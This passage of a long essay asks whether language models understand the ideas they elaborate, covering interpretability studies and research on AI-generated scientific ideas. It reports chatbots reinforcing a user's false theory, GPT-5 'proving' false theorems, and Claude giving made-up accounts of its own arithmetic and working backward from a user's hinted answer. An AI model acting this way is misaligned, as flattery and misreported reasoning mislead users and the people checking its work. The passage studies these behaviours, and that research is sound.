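The delusion ended when Brooks described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. Starting a new conversation probably helped him more than switching chatbots. When the reporters had Gemini and Claude continue the original conversation from various points, both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks has since sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT caused his delusion and damaged his reputation.

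Most people with a false breakthrough don't become this ill, and many may never find out that it was false. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a post on LessWrong, offers them some checks. It begins with the prior, pointing out that far more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, and that most new ideas in science turn out to be wrong anyway. It then advises them to show the idea to a leading model they have never discussed it with. This is good advice, but the second model's approval is weak evidence if its likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for some of the models in the table.

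A commenter on *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* proposes a harder test. The person must know the state of the art well enough to read the important papers at a professional level, and must have done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. The commenter says most such breakthroughs are guesses without numbers. This test is more useful than a second opinion because bad ideas fail it much more often than good ones.

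### People who argue well for false ideas

People can also make a good case for something false. Barristers do it for clients who turn out to be guilty, and *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) points out that scientists throughout history have proposed elegant explanations that proved wrong. A barrister who can argue either side of a case probably understands it better than one who can argue only one. So defending a false idea does not show that a system fails to understand it.

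The results of BrokenMath partly support this reply. On problems that required a proof, GPT-5 claimed to prove the false version 47.7 per cent of the time when it had failed to solve the original, and 21.5 per cent of the time when it had solved it. In the latter cases, it apparently had the knowledge to reject the false theorem but did not use it. However, a smaller model graded the original proofs, so some of the problems counted as solved may not have been. Petrov and colleagues report no comparison with people, and a student who reads "show that" in an exam may also trust the examiner and use an unjustified last step to reach the stated result.

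The comparison with a barrister fails in one respect. A barrister usually knows which parts of the case are weak and will say so in private if a colleague asks, but Brooks asked in private more than 50 times without getting such an answer. Asking a system to tell a sound idea from an unsound one, when it has no reason to favour either, tests its understanding better than seeing whether it will argue for both. The model that Cheng and colleagues started with failed that test completely, and their training improved it only somewhat.

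*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* adds that people have safeguards against their own persuasive errors, such as experiments, debate and new evidence, which a language model lacks unless someone gives it tools or supervises it. A scientist with a wrong theory has colleagues who would like to refute it, but for three weeks the only reviewer of Brooks's theory was the AI system that had co-written it.

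Even if a system understands an idea perfectly, its essay may be no evidence that the idea is true. A brilliant closing speech can show a jury that the barrister understands the case, but the jury still has to look at the evidence to decide whether the client is innocent.

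## Evidence from inside the models

Two systems could use different methods to write the same essay on newcomers in science. One might work out from Jones's assumptions that people in deep fields specialise, while the other assembles the same sentences from stored economics papers. A reader can't tell which is which from the essays alone. But a language model's weights and activity are numbers in a computer's memory, so researchers with access to the model can read them, change them and run the model again. They call this mechanistic interpretability.

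Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on it to argue that language models contain structures comparable to human understanding, and so are not just practical versions of Blockhead. Like Kvanvig and Grimm, they think understanding consists in grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, and principled understanding connects facts under a rule.

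### Concepts

A model's activity for a token at one layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Many researchers think models represent an entity or property as a direction in this space, called a feature. Models seem to have more features than neurons, so the directions overlap and a single neuron contributes to many features.

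To pull the features apart, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a second network on the activity in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. This network, a sparse autoencoder, approximates the activity x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of a feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both approximation error and feature activity, and the second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. The largest version had about 34 million features, but roughly 65 per cent of them stayed inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active at once, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

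Anthropic reported that one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many forms, including mentions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and even photographs, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. A feature for bridges or landmarks in general would respond to these too, so the researchers also checked whether this one was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model rate about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active. When it was very active, the text was nearly always about the bridge. Weaker activity also occurred on text about other bridges and tourist attractions.

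*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" gives a false sense of security, because most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Strong activity can still indicate the bridge if it is rare. But weak activity is also part of the model's processing, and the name doesn't explain its role.

Researchers can also amplify a feature to find out what it does, a method called steering. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's answers began to focus on the bridge when the feature was amplified. With the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model uses the feature rather than producing it as a by-product. The experiment shows that the feature can change what the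 model writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary conversation, when its activity stays far below that level.

### A changing state of the world

A model can store some facts as fixed connections between features, such as one from the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco. A board game is harder because the facts keep changing. In Othello, when a player traps a line of opposing discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change colour, so the list of past moves does not directly show each disc's current colour.

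Beckmann and Queloz describe experiments by Li and colleagues, who trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board. It still predicted legal moves, even when they kept a quarter of all possible games out of its training and tested it on those games.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers used probes, small programs used to try to read a fact from a model's activity. A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activity and w and b are learned from labelled examples. A positive result counts as detecting the fact. Linear probes for "black" and "white" did badly, although more complicated ones had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. Nanda and colleagues then used linear probes for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and these read all 64 squares almost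 perfectly.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Both teams therefore edited the representation of the board, for example by changing a black disc to white. The model then chose moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. This is better evidence than the amplified bridge feature, because the edit gives a disc a value it could normally have, and the researchers could predict which moves should become legal.

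Othello has only 64 squares and no hidden information, so tracking an Othello board doesn't guarantee that a model can keep track of an economy. Even in Othello, the model relied less on its internal representation of the board near the end of the game, when simpler rules of thumb may have been enough.

### Memorising a table and then finding the rule

The best evidence for principled understanding comes from a tiny model that Nanda and colleagues trained to add with a modulus of 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours. If a total reaches 113, you subtract 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The researchers gave the model examples of correct sums but never the rule.

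The model soon got all its training examples right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late switch from memorising to generalising grokking, and they discovered it because someone forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday.

When Nanda and colleagues examined the trained model, they found that it was treating numbers as angles. The number a becomes a rotation by a/113 of a full circle. To add two numbers, the model combines their rotations using two formulas from trigonometry:

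cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

A rotation past the full circle ends up back near the start, so the model doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is highest when c matches the combined rotation:

score(c) = Σ cos[2πk(a + b − c) / 113]

The sum runs over several circles, and k is how many times faster a circle turns than the slowest one. The trained model combined five circles. The table scores some possible answers to 55 + 71 using three circles, with speeds picked for illustration.

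| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.443 | 2.44 |
| 69 | −1.000 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.85 |

On the slowest circle, 12 scores almost as high as 13. The fastest circle separates the two clearly, but on it a distant number such as 69 also has a fairly high score. Only 13 has the maximum score on every circle, and no wrong answer has a total above 2.7.

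The model switched from memorised answers to a compact method because training penalised large weights, and the compact method drew a smaller penalty than a stored table. The researchers disabled the circuit at various points in training, and separately disabled everything else, to measure how well each part worked alone. They found that the circuit was already forming while the model still relied on memorised answers, and that accuracy on new sums jumped only when the memorised answers faded.

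This closely matches Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding as compression. The early model resembles his fellow student who memorised the proof, and the later one resembles the logician who rebuilds the proof from a few rules. But the model's achievement is very narrow. It can draw the right conclusion from new pairs of numbers, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list, but it can't explain the rule or switch to a modulus of 114 without more training.

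### Shallow methods running alongside

Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that large models usually work like this. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, from word-for-word memory and shallow shortcuts to circuits that follow a principle. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", two pathways contribute to the answer. One promotes sports in general because of the words "plays" and "sport", and the other connects Jordan with basketball.

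Models sometimes rely on a shallow method even when they have a better one. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to content can override it. As a result, models are less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruit. Similarly, when a seed idea sounds strange, a system might be able to work out what follows from it and still write what usually follows from more familiar ideas.

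A mixture of this kind could also explain why models in the potemkin study contradicted themselves, since different questions about a concept may activate different mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success doesn't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or many shortcuts. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think we are better at overriding them in favour of a simpler explanation.

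### Orbits without gravity

A model can predict very well without finding the principle behind what it predicts. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network that most language models use, on the paths of planets. It learned to predict them accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further on a small number of examples that gave the gravitational force at points along an orbit. Newton's law for this force is

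F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had already organised its predictions around this law should have needed few examples to get the forces right. This one got them wrong, and when a program searched for a formula that fitted its answers, the result was a nonsensical law.

The test measures what the model learns easily, so it doesn't directly show how the model predicts orbits. The model may have found some other compact description. Kepler's laws, for example, give the shape of an orbit without using the concept of force. But someone with only Kepler's laws for our solar system could not say how the orbits would change if the sun were twice as heavy, and that kind of question matters in the theories of understanding.

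More data of the same kind may not help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces did not emerge even with 20 billion training tokens. As its subtitle indicates, the paper looks to inductive biases instead, the built-in preferences that make a network settle on one pattern rather than another. The modular addition model supports this approach, because it did find the rule, but only when training rewarded small weights.

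### A wrong account of its own addition

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at around 92. Another used something like a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers found no sign of this method in its activity, which showed the same two pathways.

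The explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the one the model used. Claude learned to add because that helped it predict numbers, and it learned to explain addition from people's explanations. Nothing in training ensured that its explanation would match its method. People also give mistaken accounts of how they reached a conclusion, but a user may expect a computer program to have a reliable record of its own steps.

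In another test, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had got 4. Claude could not calculate the cosine directly. Instead, it divided 4 by 5, wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and presented its steps as if it had calculated the cosine first and then reached the user's answer. With an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what it did internally, and a wrong hint did not change the result.

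The cosine example is worrying for elaboration because a user's seed idea is often a conclusion, and the system may have worked backwards from it to find the essay's reasons. Those reasons could still be good, since a mathematician can also guess a theorem first and look for a proof later. The user can judge the system's explanation of why deeper fields don't have older beginners by whether the argument is valid and fits the evidence. But if they ask how the system thought of it, the answer may be a plausible story, and they can't check it from the text.

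### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside newer Anthropic models for representations that a model is able to report. For each layer, they measured how a small change in activity affects the activity at the last layer, from which the model picks its words, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

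J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer is the activity at the chosen layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. For each token in the vocabulary, such as "spider", this gives a direction that makes the model more likely to write that token at some point. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at any time. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that these few directions can describe.

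Some of the experiments concern only what the model reports. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and the direction for "soccer" was active before it answered "Soccer". When they replaced that direction with the one for "rugby", it answered "Rugby".

Other experiments show that the model reasons with the same representations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it activated "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. A single swap of France for China also changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. However, in a larger test that included months, animals and numbers,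 only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

The model uses the J-space for only some of what it does with a concept. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the J-space over many layers reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero, while scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed. Summaries and sonnets got worse, so an essay probably depends on the J-space for some of its content, even if much of its fluency comes from elsewhere.

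These results are relevant to what the model understands as well as what it can report, because it uses one representation to reach several conclusions. They may also help explain the mistaken account of addition. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and affected its answer. So asking a model about a task can bring something into the J-space that wasn't there while the model did the task.

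Anthropic's researchers studied their own company's models, using a method that can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the research at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the research, and they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers while the paper was still changing. Their commentary is therefore informed, but it is not an independent replication.

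### Whether a working feature is a concept

Beckmann and Queloz take two criteria from recent work by Yetman and Williams. To represent something, a feature must help cause the model's reliable behaviour towards that thing, and the model must use the feature in a way that explains the model's success. The board in the Othello model meets both criteria. The bridge feature clearly affects the model's behaviour, but steering only made the model worse at answering questions, so steering doesn't show that the feature helps the model succeed.

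A sceptic can reply that any system that predicts a complicated process has to track, in some form, what drives that process. A climate model has jet streams somewhere in its calculations, and a suitable program could find them, but nobody says that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the Othello board is easy to read with linear probes, that its internal layout resembles a real board, and that editing it changes the model's moves. They admit that the resemblance may come partly from the method, because a weaker version appeared even with probes trained on random data about the moves. The edits are stronger evidence, but editing a jet stream in a climate model would also change its forecast.

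The criteria may be enough for representation, but they seem too weak for concepts. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms, which switches off the heating. The strip's bending causes the thermostat's behaviour and explains why it works, yet the thermostat doesn't have the concept of temperature. It has no concepts to combine with that of temperature and draws no conclusions from it, so it fails the conditions that Evans and Peacocke set.

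Beckmann and Queloz also mention the view that concepts must allow for mistakes. Training selects features for what they do, so a bridge feature's response to a tunnel could count as a mistake. But a thermostat can malfunction too, so the possibility of error alone may not show that a system has concepts.

We have more reason to attribute a concept to a language model than to a thermostat if the model uses the relevant feature in many different inferences. Swapping France for China is therefore better evidence of a concept than amplifying the bridge feature, although the swap worked much less reliably for other subjects. Having a concept is probably a matter of degree, with no fixed number of inferences required.

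### Testing a newly supplied idea

These experiments involved concepts the model had met many times in training, such as France or spiders, or small tasks with a fixed set of rules. None tested a new idea that a user had just explained in the prompt, after the weights had stopped changing. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish crystallised understanding, the ability to apply principles learned in training, from fluid understanding, the ability to find and use a new principle on the spot. The circuit for modular addition is evidence only of crystallised understanding.

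They cite ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, as a sign that language models lack much of the second. This is out of date for the first version of ARC, on which newer models such as OpenAI's o3 have scored highly. But a high score doesn't show whether a model represents each new rule and reasons from it or gets its answers some other way.

An experiment on seed ideas could begin by giving a model definitions of two invented kinds of scientific field. In a "brell" field, every new result replaces an old one, so the amount newcomers have to learn stays the same. In a "tovic" field, newcomers have to repeat every past discovery in order. The researchers would swap the two words in half of the runs so that their sound couldn't affect the results.

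They would then describe many imaginary fields of each kind without using either word. They could find the model's representation of brell fields by averaging its activity over the descriptions of those fields and subtracting its average over all the descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar method for unspoken reasoning steps, and it works for ideas that have no token of their own. The researchers would repeat the measurement without giving the model the definitions. If the same pattern appeared, it would represent something the model had already learned, such as the difference between growth and stability.

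Next, they would replace the brell pattern with the tovic one while the model answered questions it had not seen before, such as whether training will take longer in fifty years, or whether newcomers could still qualify if a fire destroyed the records of early experiments. If all the answers changed to fit the other definition, the model would be using one representation of the new idea to work out its consequences. If only its answer to "which kind of field is this?" changed, the pattern would affect how the model labels the field but not how it reasons about it. If nothing changed, the researchers might have found the wrong pattern, or the model might be using the definitions in the prompt each time.

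Finally, the model would write a 2,000-word essay on brell fields once normally, once with the brell pattern suppressed, and once, as a control, with an unrelated pattern of the same strength suppressed. If suppressing the brell pattern left the prose fluent but made the consequences stop following from the definition, and suppressing the unrelated pattern did not have this effect, the normal essay would have depended on a representation of the idea. If the essay were just as accurate without the brell pattern, its correct consequences must have come from something else.

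## Expert judgments of ideas that AI systems generate

The experiment on brell fields would require access to a model's internal activity. Researchers can more easily give a system a problem, collect its ideas and ask experts to rate them without telling them which ideas came from people. These ratings are the closest researchers have come to measuring generative power, because the experts judge whether an idea is new and promising, not just whether it reads well.

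### Ratings on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared researchers in language processing with an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They paid 49 researchers to write one project proposal each about new ways of prompting language models. The agent wrote proposals on the same topics, and a language model rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the prose would not reveal their source. In a small check, experts identified the source only half the time, no better than guessing. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, scored the proposals from 1 to 10 in 298 reviews.

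The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty, and the human ones 4.84. A third group, which the first author picked by hand from the agent's output, averaged 5.81. The 0.8-point gap between AI and human proposals is a little under half a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal curve, a random review of an AI proposal gives a higher novelty score than a random review of a human one about five times in eight. Reviewers also rated the AI proposals slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

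The agent had some advantages over the researchers. It generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic and ranked them, while each researcher submitted one idea. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it in about the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. So the experiment compared the agent's top-ranked ideas with roughly a researcher's median idea. Only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas were distinct, and the rest were near-duplicates. This duplication is probably as important as the novelty score for judging generative power, since near-duplicates add little to the number of ideas produced.

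Reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas, the other half agreed only 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For papers submitted to a major AI conference, agreement was 71.9 per cent. Averaging hundreds of reviews can still reveal a real difference, but asking two or three experts about a single idea reveals little about how good it is.

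Nobody questioned the agent about its proposals. It may have understood why a method should work, or its ranking step may have picked a promising combination out of thousands. The reviewers would have read the same text either way, so even perfect ratings would not have shown whether the agent understood the method.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

A year later, for *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. They randomly assigned a human idea to 19 researchers and an AI idea to 24, without revealing the source. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on experiments and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers blind. The table gives the average scores for these 43 ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

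| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On all four measures, the scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The lead is significant on most measures if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but they aren't, because four or five people reviewed each paper. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but it doesn't show that they were worse.

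The fall in the AI ideas' novelty ratings is odd, because the participants were not allowed to change the proposed method, so the ideas were as new as before. Stricter reviewers can't explain the fall either, since the ratings for the human ideas' novelty hardly changed. Some of the novelty the first reviewers saw probably came from details of the proposals or from results they imagined.

One AI proposal on cultural differences planned to have native speakers rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this human evaluation could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the proposal used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the substitution. But only six AI ideas had their human evaluation replaced in this way, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. A larger cause of the change in scores was probably that the first reviewers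 often assumed the method would work, while the later ones could see the results and the missing comparisons. An idea's score before the work did not reliably predict its score afterwards.

Both studies used a model from 2024 and a narrow kind of project, so they are now mainly useful as a warning about ratings. They don't show how good current models' ideas are.

### Hypotheses for the authors' own papers

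Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, ran a much larger survey in which scientists judged ideas about problems they had worked on themselves. A language model extracted the puzzle, the background and the authors' hypotheses from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The researchers discarded material that came too close to revealing the hypotheses, then gave only the puzzle and background to 26 models. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models and two were "deep research" systems that could search the web.

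Each author received five AI hypotheses about their own paper. They rated how novel and feasible each one was, how likely it was to be true, and how willing they would be to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The ratings were around the middle of the scale in every field.

The word "negate" in the title refers to null hypotheses, which are explicit claims that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. People seldom propose these, and all 26 models did so even less often. According to the paper's abstract, no model proposes them spontaneously, but the results describe them only as rare.

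Jones's finding that inventors in most fields start at about the same age is very close to a null claim. Someone who proposes that there is no difference needs to know why others would expect one and have a reason to think they are wrong. Bao and colleagues think models rarely propose such claims because failed experiments and abandoned ideas mostly stay in scientists' notebooks and out of the training data.

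The comparison between models and people is not quite fair, because the human hypotheses came from finished papers, whose authors had seen their results, while the models had only the puzzle. The survey also measured what models do by default. A user who asked for reasons to expect no effect would presumably get some, but the user would then have supplied the idea.

"Diverge" refers to the variety of hypotheses. The chat models tended to produce similar hypotheses for the same paper, while the reasoning models covered a wider range. If several chatbots give a user the same idea, their agreement is therefore not independent evidence for it.

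Scientists favoured AI ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance by converting each hypothesis to a vector (a list of numbers) and calculating how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that ideas scoring 0.1 higher in resemblance were rated about a third of a point higher for probable truth and lower for novelty by about the same amount, on a nine-point scale. The scientists were also more willing to adopt such ideas, even after the researchers controlled for the three quality ratings.

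The authors had already tested their own hypotheses, so if an AI system suggested something close to what they had found, they had good reason to think it was true and not new. The remaining preference for such ideas is harder to justify, because it means that a system can raise its chance of adoption by proposing what a scientist already thinks. Willingness to adopt also depended more on probable truth than on novelty. An extra point for truth went with 0.31 points more willingness, and an extra point for novelty with 0.12 points more.

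The researchers also looked for null claims in the abstracts of 39 million papers. The share of medical and social science papers with no null claims had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The researchers attribute the rise to the use of language models, though the timing alone doesn't rule out other causes.

### Ideas that were already in print

A reviewer who calls an idea novel means that they haven't seen it before. In the 2024 study, reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal, too little for a thorough literature search. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research documents might copy earlier work, and to look for the source. The experts judged that 24 per cent of 50 documents either paraphrased an existing method step for step or borrowed significantly from existing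 work. None of these documents acknowledged the original, and automatic plagiarism detectors missed them.

Twelve documents out of 50 is a small number, and if the 50 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. The count may be too low because experts can miss sources. It may also be too high because people who are looking for similarities may be too quick to call something borrowed.

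Automated research systems usually have a novelty check, which searches for related papers and rejects ideas that seem too close to them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested seven such checks and their own, ClaimNov. They had a language model disguise each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal in four different ways, and gave the checks a small pool of older papers that included the source. A good check should reject the disguised copy, but accept it once the source is removed from the pool. It should also accept ideas that were new at the time and that other researchers later published. To find such ideas, the team had one model generate 3,000 proposals and another search later papers for the contributions those proposals described.

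| Novelty check | Disguised copies it rejected (of 380) | Copies it rejected with the source removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| Filter from Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
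| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter from the 2024 study caught every copy because it rejected nearly everything. It was only 1.04 times as likely to reject a copy as a new idea, so a rejection is almost no evidence of copying. CoI-Agent was about 25 times as likely to reject a copy as a new idea. ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and AI-Scientist-v2 had no clear rule for rejecting ideas, so Liu and colleagues had to set one, and a different threshold might have given better results.

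ClaimNov splits a proposal into one to four claims, each about a problem, a method, a resource or a result. It finds similar claims in older papers and rates how fully they cover the new one, from 1 for unrelated to 5 for complete coverage. A stronger model then reads all the matches and judges the whole proposal. When the researchers gave that model the nearest abstracts instead of the list of claims, its rejections of later-published ideas rose from 1.5 to 11.8 per cent. Rejecting any proposal with a central claim that older work covered caught all 380 copies, but it also rejected 56.8 per cent of the later-published ideas, because good new work usually includes something already known.

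A claim-by-claim check suits an elaboration well, because an essay can also combine old and new claims, and a single verdict would hide the mix. For the essay on newcomers in science, the check should trace the main mechanism to Jones, but it might find no source for the distinction between what people need to know to do the work and what they need to know to avoid repeating it.

But ClaimNov was poor at identifying the source of a borrowed claim. The researchers added one contribution from an older paper to each of 100 new proposals. ClaimNov accepted 91 of the proposals, compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. It ranked the right paper first for 25, while an ordinary keyword search did so for 74. The audit was also limited to AI research and to pools of at most 400 papers. The same model disguised the papers, generated the new ideas and acted as the judge in most of the checks. In a statistical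 test that accounted for related proposals, ClaimNov and CoI-Agent were about equally good at the main task.

### AI models as judges of novelty

Experts are slow and expensive, so many researchers let a language model rate ideas instead. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested this practice on research questions, which are easier to judge than whole projects. They gave models the older papers that had influenced a published study and asked for five new questions. They then compared these with the study's own question, which an AI model had reconstructed from the published text.

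In 50 of these comparisons, two experts who did not know where the questions came from judged which was less obvious. The first chose the published question in 78 per cent of cases and GPT-5.5's in 14 per cent. The second chose the published question in 56 per cent and GPT-5.5's in 38 per cent. The AI judges instead favoured GPT-5.5's questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 82 per cent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 52 per cent. Sycophancy doesn't explain this, since the AI judges had no user to please.

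The scoring method may partly explain the AI judges' results. They scored the published question alongside five from GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 won if any of its questions scored higher. A judge that gave random scores without ties would pick GPT-5.5 five times out of six, or 83 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly what Gemini did. So Gemini's verdicts show that it failed to detect what the experts saw, but they don't prove a preference for machine-written questions. The first expert's preference is harder to explain by chance, though the second's 28 choices against 19 could be luck.

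The experts said that many of GPT-5.5's questions imitated the form of a gap in the literature but were narrow and too tied to the papers the model had read. By an automatic measure of similarity, however, the published questions were slightly closer to those papers than GPT-5.5's were. A program that rewarded distance from earlier work would therefore have favoured the questions that the experts found narrow.

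In the scientists' survey, Bao and colleagues asked three AI systems to rate the hypotheses by the same rules as the authors, and no correlation with the authors' ratings was above 0.35. They then trained a fairly small model on the authors' ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, it correctly predicted which one an author would call more novel 69 per cent of the time. Human reviewers of conference papers agree with each other on about 61 per cent of comparisons. The trained model can predict experts' opinions rather well, but it will also reproduce their mistakes, including any failure to recognise that an idea has already been published.

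### Testing ideas against later findings

Dates can rule out copying without relying on the reviewers' limited memory. If a system has seen only material from before a certain day, and its idea first appears in other people's work after that day, the system cannot have copied that work.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, used this test on a search for unusual ideas. They reduced 16,068 papers about language models to 273 recurring components. One program scored how well three components fitted together, and another scored how likely existing groups of researchers were to think of the combination. The search looked for combinations that fitted well but few people were in a position to propose. In Boden's terms, the search combined familiar ideas without changing any rules.

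Using data from before 2025, the programs selected less than 1 per cent of all possible combinations. Combinations from 2025 papers appeared in this selection 35.9 times as often as chance would predict. Strictly new combinations appeared at best 3.24 times as often, so most of the success probably came from combinations with some precedent. In the full method, a language model then turns the three components into a readable proposal. The model only elaborates a combination that the search picked, though a reader might credit it with the idea.

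Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, ask what allows a model to produce true statements it has never seen. Their answer depends on the monofact rate, the share of the training data that consists of facts that appear only once. If each of N documents states one fact, the rate is

μ = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / N

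Suppose a birdwatcher sees four robins, three sparrows, a wren, a heron and a kite. Three of the ten birds are species seen only once, so μ is 0.3. By a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation, the chance that the next bird is a species not yet seen is also about 30 per cent. If every species had appeared several times, the list would probably be nearly complete.

In 2024 Kalai and Vempala applied this to false statements by language models. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often they occur in the world. A calibrated model must assign some probability to facts missing from its training data, and μ estimates how much. But it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones. If the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones and all look equally plausible, nearly every new statement it writes will be false.

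Uzunoglu and colleagues drop the assumption that all unseen statements look equally plausible. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the known facts make plausible without settling. Each of these has a probability of being true between α and β. On the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods must then satisfy

α / (1 − α) ≤ discoveries / falsehoods ≤ β / (1 − β)

Let D be the expected share of the model's output that is both true and new, e its calibration error, and ρ the share of its unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Leaving out some terms that are small when there is a lot of data and true statements are rare, the result is

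α(1 − ρ)(μ − e) ≤ D ≤ β(μ + e)

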